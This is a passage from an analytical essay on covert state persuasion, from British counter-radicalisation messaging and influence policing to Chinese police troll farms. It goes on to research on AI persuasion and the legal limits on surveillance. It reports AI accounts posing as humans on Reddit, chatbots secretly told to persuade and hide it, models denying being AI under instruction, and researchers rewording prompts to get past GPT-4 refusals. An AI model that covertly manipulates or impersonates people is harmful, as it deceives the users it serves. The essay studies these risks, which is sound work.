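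A later example had less to do with terrorism. The news site Middle East Eye linked the Home Office to "This Is Woke", a Facebook and Instagram brand that offered young people critical discussion of Muslim identity, tradition and reform. One of its videos had 1.7 million views, according to the Morning Star. If the link is right, the government was secretly taking part in a religious argument among young people, almost none of whom would have joined Islamic State. As with COINTELPRO, the state had started by targeting violence and moved on to opinions it thought might lead to violence.

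The differences are large, however. Nobody has accused the unit of breaking up marriages or provoking gang fights. Many of its messages were probably true, and any young man who decided against going to Syria because of a video had reason to be grateful for it. The usual argument for secrecy is also plausible, since the people most attracted to Islamic State would be the least likely to believe a film with the Home Office's name on it.

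Critics argue that the secrecy harmed the organisations that the government wanted to help. David Miller and Narzanin Massoumi told a parliamentary committee that groups' close relationship with the government seemed to undermine their claims to independence (*Written evidence submitted by Professor David Miller and Dr Narzanin Massoumi*). CAGE's *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* complains that Muslims could no longer tell which activism was genuine. The complaint makes sense, even though CAGE campaigns against Britain's counter-terrorism policies and would be expected to object. Once people know that some community groups secretly speak for the Home Office, they have reason to doubt all of them, including those that never took part.

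Neither side has much evidence that the messages had an effect. Counts of leaflets or views show how many people a message might have reached, but not whether any of them changed their minds.

### Influence policing

British police have since adopted the same approach for ordinary crime. Ben Collier, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, explains in *Influence Government* that these campaigns began in counter-radicalisation under Prevent and then spread to other subjects. Horgan, Collier and colleagues call the result influence policing, which they define in *Influence Policing* (2024) as a combination of social marketing, theories of behaviour change and the targeting tools that online platforms sell to advertisers.

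The researchers collected about 12,000 adverts from Meta's public library of Facebook and Instagram adverts. The adverts came from police forces, government departments and charities that work with them. The researchers also interviewed communications staff at Police Scotland and read the planning documents for seven campaigns.

The National Crime Agency, which fights serious and organised crime in Britain, is the clearest example of this form of crime prevention. When someone searched for an illegal online service, the agency showed them an advert saying that using it was a crime and that they could be prosecuted. A related campaign, Cyber Choices, reached young people and their parents through their searches on Google and YouTube. It told teenagers with technical skills that they could have a good career if they stayed within the law.

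Some evidence supports the search adverts. Collier and three co-authors reported in 2019 that attacks on British targets by "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, stopped growing while the adverts ran, but attacks in the United States continued to rise. The result is encouraging, though some other difference between the two countries may explain it.

These adverts also support the view that persuasion is gentler than arrest. A 15-year-old who sees the warning and closes the page has no criminal record, and the police avoid an investigation. It is hard to see what he has lost compared with someone whose home is raided early in the morning.

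But police need a reason to suspect someone before they arrest him, and he can challenge the arrest in court, whereas they can show him an advert without suspicion and leave him nothing to challenge. Because each message does so little harm, police can also send it to far more people than they could arrest. That mildness is a reason to prefer adverts to arrest for someone who is about to commit a crime, but a much weaker reason to use them on everyone who resembles such a person.

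A charity that helps people leave the far right showed different adverts to young people, their parents and social workers. It chose the young people partly by their interest in sports and personalities, some only tenuously linked to the far right, and excluded those who liked left-wing or progressive causes. Many of the adverts went to a few dozen very small villages. Horgan and colleagues suspect that the villages were chosen using intelligence about far-right recruitment, but acknowledge that this is speculation. They class the campaign among those run by charities with state support, and found that such campaigns sometimes used another organisation as a front, so viewers could not tell that a public authority was involved.

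The Home Office aimed another campaign at migrants in northern France and Belgium who might try to cross the Channel in small boats. It divided them into more than 650 audiences, some of fewer than a thousand people, such as Vietnamese speakers in Brussels or Calais who were away from their families. The adverts showed sinking boats, dogs searching lorries and military-style drones. A government may reasonably warn people about the real danger of drowning, but the designers of these adverts were trying to frighten people who may have had a valid claim to asylum, and they made little use of the government's name.

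Police communications staff also considered their own organisation's reputation. One officer at Police Scotland compared public confidence in the police to the brand of a company like Coca-Cola. The force's That Guy campaign, which urged men to challenge friends who mistreat women, was partly a way to improve how people saw the police. That campaign was open and its cause was good, but a department responsible for both crime prevention and the force's image may find it hard to separate the two. In a covert campaign, nobody outside the force could check which one a message served.

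### Police as propagandists: China

Chinese police are accused of going much further in the same direction. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese security services track and harass US-based dissidents online* records that on 17 April 2023 American prosecutors announced charges against officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's national police. One complaint accused 34 officers of using fake accounts to harass Chinese dissidents in the United States and spread government propaganda. The US Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* alleges that they belonged to a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group and created thousands of personas, some presented as Americans. The allegations have not been tested at trial, and the accused are believed to be in China.

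According to the complaint, new members received a guide on setting up accounts with temporary email addresses and on posting without appearing to flood a platform. The group rewarded officers who ran several personas without being detected. Members also allegedly posted threats in the chat of a video meeting commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre, and drowned out another meeting with loud music and screaming. SC Media reports that an FBI affidavit describes shifts of four to ten officers working around the clock. Yet many of the profiles had no more than a dozen followers, judging by the screenshots examined in Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics*.

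These officers did not have to stretch the idea of crime prevention very far. Chinese law makes it a crime to incite subversion of state power, and the authorities apply this law to peaceful critics. Police who silence a dissident can therefore describe their work as preventing crime.

In February 2026 OpenAI published evidence that such work had continued. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations large-scale and sustained, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

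In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and emails to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms. None of the YouTube videos it identified had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108.

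The reports describe a much larger effort. According to one, there were 300 operators in a single province. Another listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user also said that teams had tried Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers, where no foreign company could refuse a request or close an account. OpenAI could not confirm this. The reports may be exaggerated because they were written for superiors, but OpenAI matched several claims to material online.

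Harassment seems to have worked better than propaganda. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. In one operation, staff insulted the dissident Hui Bo on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not verify the complaints, but X had restricted his account. The FBI's results were similar. Its most damaging letters relied on private knowledge about one person, while a reprinted article sent to 50 people probably changed few minds. Neither the FBI nor the Chinese police could hold a long, friendly conversation with every target. Experiments on AI persuasion have since tested the effects of such conversations.

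### A chatbot that said what it was for

Persuasion to prevent crime can also be open. In March 2022 the reThink chatbot went live on the British version of the pornography site Pornhub, whose owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms associated with child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* explains that anyone who searched for one of these terms saw a warning that this was illegal and the chatbot, which pointed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their own thoughts or behaviour. The foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, built the project with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity behind Stop It Now. Aylo neither paid for the project nor received money from it, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children*.

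Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues studied the results in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), using Aylo's search data and records from the two charities. The warning and chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. Users asked for more information 1,656 times, about once per 1,700 displays, and clicked through to Stop It Now 490 times. Scanlan reports in *reThink Chatbot* that the charity identified 68 callers who had used the chatbot.

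Asking for help was only one possible good outcome, so these small numbers don't measure the full effect of the warnings. Most sessions contained a single search for abuse material, and in most of them the user did not repeat it after the warning. These searches also fell significantly over the trial. In WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, Scanlan concluded that "the deterrence messages do work".

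The evidence for the chatbot itself is weaker. According to the executive summary of *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, a warning message had been running since March 2021, a year before the chatbot was added. The two then appeared together, so the figures don't show the separate effect of each. Without a comparison group that saw no warning, it is also hard to know how many people would have stopped anyway or how many went to look on another site. Still, the researchers published data on what people did next, which is far better evidence than a count of leaflets.

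### Did secrecy help?

The National Crime Agency's adverts and the warnings on Pornhub depended on people knowing that what they were doing was illegal and that someone had noticed. Secrecy would have made both less effective. A teenager has more reason to close the page when the warning comes from the police than when it comes from a stranger in a chat room.

The FBI's cruellest operations depended on secrecy. The husband would hardly have treated the letter about his wife as a friend's warning if he had known it came from the Bureau. But agents could have put their name to the rabbi's article and lost little beyond some embarrassment. Chinese officers who posed as Americans also needed secrecy, but it gained them almost nothing because most of their posts reached so few people.

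RICU has the strongest case that secrecy was useful, because its audience distrusted the government. The Pornhub results do not refute this, since a man searching for abuse images already knows that the law is against him, whereas someone drawn to Islamic State may find it more appealing because the government disapproves. But officials could instead have funded Muslim groups openly and let them write their own messages, or labelled the videos and accepted a smaller audience.

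They could also have tested the claim by showing the same film to two groups of volunteers, telling only one group who had paid for it, and asking both about their views some weeks later. Nothing public about the unit seems to include such a comparison. If the film persuaded people nearly as well when labelled, the Home Office had no good reason to hide its role.

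## Does conversational AI make such drift more likely?

FBI agents had to write each of Lester Johnson's letters themselves, and the Chinese police needed hundreds of staff to produce posts that hardly anyone read. Conversational AI could make the slide from crime prevention into persuasion more likely if it changed minds better than those officials did. It could also do so by being cheap and easy to redirect, since officials could then start without seriously deciding to. The evidence that AI is cheap and easy to redirect is stronger than the evidence that it can secretly change people's politics.

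### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit discussion forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, but the forum's rules forbid AI-generated arguments. Anyone who changes their mind can award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

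The researchers, who remained anonymous, explained their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each suitable post, language models wrote 16 draft replies. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. For some posts, the models saw only the post. For others, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics for the drafts to use. The remaining posts got replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

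Replies that used the personal guesses earned a delta 18% of the time, replies without them 17%, and replies from the model trained on past successes 9%. Other users' comments earned one about 3% of the time. The researchers concluded that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The data cannot support that conclusion. The researchers randomized which of their three methods they used on a post, but not whether a human or an AI replied. They avoided posts that needed recent knowledge, and they compared the best of 16 drafts with whatever other users happened to write. They also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them, which left 478, and posters may be more likely to delete a post after an argument that went badly. People also award deltas partly out of courtesy, and nobody asked the posters for their views before and after. The three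 methods can be compared fairly because they were assigned at random, and that comparison suggests that guessing people's personal traits made almost no difference.

After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit let them publish the comments. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model label all 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, and checked samples by hand. They found that 67.2% of the comments mentioned somebody's identity, but this includes comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. In 42.9%, the account claimed an identity for itself. This figure is more informative because software wrote the comments and has no such identity.

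According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand to make sure none was harmful. The LURE team relied on the same safeguard when its chatbot wrote to sellers on Telegram. Manual review evidently doesn't help much if the reviewers see nothing wrong with impersonating a rape victim.

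Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account. Even at six each, 33 accounts would have earned 198, but the Zurich team's rates imply fewer than 90 on the 478 posts it counted. Deleted posts may explain some of the gap, or the range may cover only the more successful accounts. Outsiders cannot settle this because the published archive doesn't record which model or method produced each comment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said the results would not be published.

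### Persuasion in paid conversations

Controlled trials avoid most of these problems, because researchers randomly assign who talks to an AI and ask everyone's opinion before and after. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates GPT-4 was given the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When it had these details, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than after debating a human, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. Without them, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

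The team at first reported that the personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. An *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

A much larger study also found that personal data adds little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues. An average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side on a scale of 0 to 100. Personal data added less than half a point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model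 from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

These results suggest that police files would hardly help a force manipulate people, which is reassuring. But a force would not need the best commercial model, or the cooperation of the company that owns it, to do so. Its persona might also make false claims, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to rely on information, a later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

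In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Another eight hours of coaching, in which 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

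But the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it had no advantage over the coached debaters. An undercover chatbot would have to accept these limits, because long, instant replies in a group chat would give it away. It might still argue as well as a champion debater, in as many conversations as a police force wanted.

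AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 14,779 British adults. In the second, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The AI increased signing most among people who already supported the cause, but shifted opinions most among those who did not.

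This finding is more worrying for Tom, the quarry campaigner who talked of burning down the site office, than for people who disagree with him. A persona would probably find it easier to push Tom into acting on a view he already holds than to convert an opponent, so the risk of entrapment may be greater than the risk of conversion. The finding may not extend to arson, though, because arson can lead to years in prison and signing a petition carries almost no risk.

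Together, the trials show that a short conversation with an AI can change the opinions people report and get them to take small political actions. Participants were paid to have these conversations, so the trials can't be used to estimate how often this would happen without payment.

### A week of false friendship

An undercover officer needs people's trust more than a winning argument. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could earn trust over a week. They were studying romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online for weeks before asking them to invest money. The 22 participants each messaged two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was software built on commercial language models. It split its replies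 into short messages, added typing errors and delays, and sometimes wrote first if the chat went quiet.

The AI and human partners both followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. At the end, participants trusted the AI significantly more, and 46% of them (ten people) tried a phone app it recommended, compared with 18% (four people) for the human partner. The partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners also chatted as part of their normal jobs, and may have shown less interest than software that can keep asking questions indefinitely. Most participants came from a university's circles, and the instructions required them to keep talking.

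So the study is weak evidence that AI earns more trust than people do, but better evidence that AI can maintain a false identity for a week. One participant asked the AI partner whether it was using AI, believed its claim to be typing between work projects, and learned the truth only at the debriefing. Nobody has shown that software could keep this up for the years that Special Demonstration Squad (SDS) officers spent in political groups, although people in those groups would have had less reason to suspect a member they had known for longer.

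### How little has to change

A persona built for elicitation has to sound human, remember what people have told it, show interest and choose a good moment to ask. Persuasion needs the same abilities. In the WhatsApp study, the software spent six days getting to know people and on the seventh asked them to do something. The same system did both because it loaded a new agenda each morning, and the last agenda included the request.

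In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect of a new instruction more directly. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most with a chatbot's help, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told it to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, the share was still 40.7%, and people correctly identified the promoted books less than 10% of the time.

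The experiment shows that an operator can turn a helpful chatbot into a persuader by rewriting its instructions, and that most users won't notice. Five models from different companies gave similar results. The figures are unlikely to be similar in politics, because people care more about a quarry next to their village than about a free e-book.

A human officer whose superior tells him to talk Tom out of a lawful campaign may object, ask for the order in writing or go to a journalist. Commercial models also refuse some requests, but the LURE researchers got around many of GPT-4's refusals by rewording their prompts. A force that ran its own model could also train it not to refuse. One person with access to Maya's instructions could then change her from a listener to a persuader in a few minutes.

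Getting people to disclose information and changing their political views may be different skills. In the petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a method changed opinions and how many signatures it won. Facts changed opinions, but they did not have the same advantage in getting people to act. If even these two kinds of persuasion differ, a persona that is good at getting people to talk may be poor at changing their politics. A persona posing as a 24-year-old student would also sound odd if it suddenly recited statistics about limestone. The skills probably overlap most when the persona asks for a favour or an action, as the software in the WhatsApp study did. None of these experiments tested the overlap directly by building a system for elicitation and then redirecting it to political persuasion.

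### What a conversation costs

Suppose a police force wants to keep in touch with 300 people by sending each of them ten messages a day. Assume that an officer takes 95 seconds to write a message, as the debaters did, or 20 seconds to read a draft, and costs £45 an hour including pension and overheads. The model costs 1.5 pence per message, including processing its instructions and the earlier conversation each time. Apart from the debaters' speed, these figures are invented, but they should be roughly realistic.

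| Who writes and who checks | Staff time per day | Cost per person per day | Cost of 300 people for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer writes everything | 79 hours | £11.88 | £106,875 |
| AI writes, and an officer reads every message first | 17 hours | £2.65 | £23,850 |
| AI writes, and an officer reads one message in ten | 1.7 hours | £0.40 | £3,600 |
| AI writes, and nobody reads | None | £0.15 | £1,350 |

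Even if the model cost ten times as much, the unread version would cost about an eighth as much as the officer. The table leaves out the costs of the software, the false accounts, the detectives who follow up what people say, and an undercover officer's training. Pinal County's contract for Overwatch cost at least $7,200 per persona, so a force that buys a finished product may save much less.

Of the £2.65 in the second row, £2.50 pays for the officer's reading time. Once a force has switched to AI, it can therefore save much more by having officers read less than by finding a cheaper model. A manager with a tight budget would feel pressure to cut reading time even if he had no interest in politics.

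Low cost also removes an unwritten limit on the number of targets. The SDS had few officers in the field, so its managers had to choose which groups were worth an officer. With AI, adding a 301st person costs 15 pence a day, and no one has to argue that this person matters. This is an extreme case of Volokh's point about falling costs, and it seems the best reason to expect more drift with AI than with officers.

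Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than running AI models, which is why no scam compound was known to have automated a whole scam. Police forces have to pay their staff properly, so they have a stronger financial reason to automate than scammers do.

Cheap conversations don't necessarily make persuasion cheap, however, because people also have to be reached. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of persuading voters with chatbots, and they counted the cost of reaching voters as well as convincing them. The experiments that paid people to listen avoided the problem of reaching them.

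### The case that AI would be safer than officers

The best evidence against the fear of covert AI persuasion comes from an eight-week experiment in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive chat moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

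Four in ten people with the secret version never heard about basic income from the chatbot, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to create openings. Those who did hear about it changed their views only slightly more. People with the secret version also seem to have sensed something, as they were a little more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

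The experiment is convincing evidence that a company or government that secretly changed a general-purpose assistant would probably win over few people, at least in eight weeks and on a single issue. It is less relevant to a persona like Maya in a campaign's group chat, where people discuss the quarry every day and she can raise it whenever she likes. The chatbot's secret arguments were short asides, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Maya would still persuade few people if she kept to such asides, and she would attract attention if she argued at length.

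The effects also fade. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion after a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A month-long effect still matters just before an election or a planning decision, but an agency that wanted a lasting change would have to keep the persona in place and risk its discovery.

Supporters of covert AI can also argue that it is easier to control than a person. The Undercover Policing Inquiry has spent years reconstructing what SDS officers did from reports in which the officers chose what to include, whereas a chatbot's operator can keep every word. The Reddit archive let Jaidka and Ahmed examine the covert accounts' comments more than a year later without relying on anyone's memory, but it contains only what the accounts wrote. Someone who read Maya's transcript without her instructions could see that she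 discouraged Tom but not whether anyone had told her to.

Operators can also give software fixed limits, such as never writing to someone first, as Sweetie's designers did. A program can apply such a rule in every conversation, whereas a tired officer may forget it. How well a limit holds depends on how it is built in. AI companies try to train their models to admit that they are AI, yet one added instruction was enough to stop this in the WhatsApp study. Gressel and colleagues then put five questions such as "Are you a bot?" to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each, and the models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers. Separate filters and logs may be more reliable than instructions, but whoever can change them can remove them, so fixed limits protect people from the software's mistakes much better than from its owner.

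The argument about motives is the strongest. Software has no sexual desire and no career to advance, and it cannot father a child with someone it is spying on. This would have made an enormous difference to the women whom undercover officers deceived into sexual relationships. Some harm would remain, because people also grow attached to software. After the WhatsApp study, one participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

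Replacing an officer with a chatbot would remove the officer's motives but not the institution's. SDS managers encouraged their officers to become branch treasurers, and FBI headquarters approved the letter that helped break up a marriage. None of these studies compares how often officers and chatbots overstep their instructions, but history suggests that much of the political spying would have gone ahead even with perfectly obedient staff.

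However, AI would weaken one of the arguments that kept the SDS going, which was that the squad would be hard to recreate. A force can close an AI operation and set up new personas within days, so a minister would risk much less by refusing to renew the operation.

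## Which limits on covert powers have held, and which have failed?

The Home Office could have ended the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS) in any year by refusing to renew it, but it kept renewing it. Limits that depend less on one department's willingness to refuse have a mixed record. Parliament has restricted British councils by statute, attorneys general have written rules for the FBI, and judges have supervised the police in New York and Memphis. Spyware companies have restricted their customers by contract, and criminal courts have thrown out cases in which the police caused the crime. None of these limits held completely, though some recovered after they failed.

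### British councils: a threshold and a magistrate

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let councils, as well as the police, use directed surveillance. A council manager could approve it to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder. Some councils used it against dog fouling.

In February 2008 Poole Borough Council, in Dorset, suspected that Jenny Paton had lied about living in the catchment area of a popular primary school. Officials spied on her family 21 times in three weeks, according to The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying*, and the council had used the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA) in two other catchment cases. Panopticon's *Landmark IPT decision on local authority's use of RIPA* (2010) reported that officials tracked the family's car and went through their rubbish. Paton found out only because the council told her afterwards.

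She complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert powers. In its *Determination* (2010), the tribunal ruled for her, finding that checking a possibly false school application was not a proper purpose under the Act. The council apologised and said it would stop using the Act for school places, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*. But UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not stop other councils from spying on families for similar reasons.

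The government that took office in 2010 had promised to ban councils from using these powers unless a magistrate agreed and the aim was to stop serious crime, as the solicitor Ibrahim Hasan recalled. Two changes took effect on 1 November 2012. Under the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, a council's authorisation has no effect until a magistrate approves it. The other change limits councils' directed surveillance to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, plus a few offences such as selling alcohol to children, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2012). Six months is a low bar for "serious crime", but it excludes dog fouling, which is punishable only by a fine.

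The table shows how many times public bodies authorised directed surveillance. The first row comes from Statewatch's *Annual report of the Office of Surveillance Commissioners*, which covers one of the scheme's early years. The last row comes from IPCO, which scaled up nine months of figures.

| Period | Police and other law enforcement | Councils and other public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| An early year of the scheme | 26,986 | 6,398 |
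| 2012–13, when the reforms began | 9,515 | 5,827 |
| 2017, annualised | 5,989 | 1,554, including 310 by councils |

After 2012–13 the police figure fell by 37%, although the reforms did not apply to the police. The figure for other bodies fell by 73%, but about two-thirds of what remained in 2017 came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigates benefit fraud and does not need a magistrate's approval. The best earlier figure for councils alone comes from a 2010 report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which counted 8,575 operations under the Act in two years, or about 4,300 a year. That count may include other kinds of covert operation, but this could not alone explain the drop to 310. By 2017 only 22% of councils used directed surveillance.

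It is much harder to say how much of the fall the reforms caused. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner's *Annual Report* (2014) noted a downward trend that "may or may not be attributable" to the new law. Some councils had decided to give up covert work altogether, not always saying why, and public bodies in general had lost money and experienced staff. Paton's case had also embarrassed councils two years before the law changed. Trading standards officers, who catch rogue traders, thought the reform unnecessary but hoped it would at least end what they called the "RIPA witch hunt", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Councils to need approval from magistrates for surveillance from 1 November* (2012).

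The sentence threshold probably limited the use of covert powers more than magistrates' approval did. An official can look up an offence's maximum sentence before applying, whereas a magistrate has to judge each case, and many did not know the subject. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner reported that one magistrate had approved an operation retrospectively and another had signed a form containing the details of a different case.

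A threshold based on maximum prison sentences does little to limit surveillance when broad offences carry long maximums. Fraud carries up to ten years in prison however small the sum. Public nuisance, which prosecutors use against disruptive protesters, has also carried up to ten years since 2022, so a force working under the same six-month rule could easily justify watching a protest group.

The test also applies only to watching people. A council needs a magistrate's approval to use a covert human intelligence source (CHIS), but the offence can be one that carries only a fine. The 2000 Act makes authorised surveillance lawful but does not make all other surveillance unlawful. A council that cannot meet the test may therefore go ahead without an authorisation, though it risks a human rights claim, and the operation will not appear in the statistics.

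### The FBI: rules that one official can change

Attorney General Edward Levi issued the first guidelines for FBI investigations in 1976, amid the scandal over COINTELPRO. Agents could open a full investigation into a political group only if they had "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that it was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. An allegation alone allowed them to make preliminary enquiries for 90 days, but not to place a new informant in the group. By the usual count, the number of domestic security investigations fell from nearly 5,000 in March 1976 to about 600 that September.

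Congress considered putting the FBI's powers into a statute in 1979 but never passed one, so each new attorney general could rewrite the rules. In 1983 William French Smith lowered the standard for a full investigation, requiring only facts that "reasonably indicate" that a group was pursuing political goals partly through violent crime. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, John Ashcroft allowed agents to attend any public event without opening an investigation, if their purpose was to detect or prevent terrorism. He argued that agents should be able to go anywhere the public could.

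In November 2002 an FBI supervisor in Pittsburgh sent a new agent to an anti-war event, where he took photographs. The Justice Department's inspector general examined the case in a 2010 report on the FBI and advocacy groups. He found that the supervisor had been looking for a way to occupy the agent on a slow day, and that the FBI later explained the visit inaccurately. He did not find that the FBI had picked groups for their opinions, but he thought it had opened some investigations on weak evidence. In some cases, the FBI had classed suspected trespass or vandalism as terrorism.

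Michael Mukasey's 2008 guidelines loosened the FBI's limits the most by creating the "assessment", for which an agent needs an authorised purpose, such as preventing terrorism, but no facts that point to wrongdoing. During an assessment, agents may follow people and recruit informants to report on them. Undercover operations by FBI employees still require an investigation based on some information or allegation, though this is a modest requirement. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the FBI had opened more than 80,000 assessments in two years, and that about one in 25 led to a fuller investigation.

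In 32 years, the FBI went from needing facts about violence before it could place a new informant in a political group to needing only a proper purpose. The guidelines have no rule specifically for chatbots. The FBI can use informants in an assessment but not undercover employees, and it is unclear which of the two it would consider a chatbot to be.

The guidelines also give nobody rights that a court can enforce, so a group that suspects a breach can complain only to the department that wrote the guidelines. President Trump's 2025 memorandum, NSPM-7, did not change the thresholds, but agents could act on its new priorities immediately because each assessment depends on its purpose.

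Other agencies also borrow the FBI's rules, as Memphis did when it modeled its own proposal on the FBI's social media policies. At a 2020 hearing in Memphis, Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a surveillance expert on the team monitoring the city's police, testified that those policies permitted investigations without a suspected crime or "individualized suspicion of wrongdoing" (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, *Opinion and Order*, 2020).

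### New York: a judge who kept the case

In 1971 the lawyer Barbara Handschu and other activists sued the New York police for spying on political groups. The 1985 settlement set rules known as the Handschu guidelines, which allowed police to investigate political activity only if they had specific information about a crime. A panel of two police officials and one civilian had to approve undercover work.

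The police asked the court to loosen these rules in 2002, arguing that terrorists would not reveal a crime in time for it to be stopped. Judge Charles Haight agreed in 2003 and let them adopt rules modelled on Ashcroft's. Soon afterwards he learned that officers had questioned arrested anti-war protesters about their political opinions, so he made the new rules part of his court order, which allowed him to punish violations.

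In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that the police had been sending informants into mosques and plainclothes officers into Muslim cafés to listen to conversations. The next year, the commander of the intelligence division testified that the unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods had not produced a single terrorism investigation in his time there. The 1985 rules required specific information about a crime, which would have made much of this spying hard to justify.

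In 2016, the police department's inspector general reviewed the department's files on political investigations and found that more than half of the investigations had continued after their authorisation expired. On paper, a senior official had considered each application to use undercover officers and informants, but the applications were so standardised that nearly all of them contained the same typing error, which officers had been copying for over a decade.

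Haight was already considering a proposed new settlement, and he rejected it as too weak in light of these findings. The version he approved in 2017 puts a civilian lawyer in the monthly meetings where police discuss these investigations. The lawyer can report violations to the judge, and the mayor cannot abolish the post without the court's approval.

The New York settlement did not prevent the mosque surveillance. But it let the original lawyers return to a judge who already knew the case and could tighten the order as well as loosen it, while the FBI's critics had no comparable recourse.

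### Memphis: the "Bob Smith" account

Memphis accepted stricter rules than New York. Its police had a Domestic Intelligence Unit that kept files on civil rights leaders, union organisers and opponents of the Vietnam War. When residents sued in 1976, the police allegedly burned the files. In a 1978 settlement, known as the Kendrick decree, the city promised not to engage in "political intelligence", which the decree defines as gathering information on, or otherwise investigating, people's beliefs, opinions and associations. Officers may not pose as members of political groups for this purpose.

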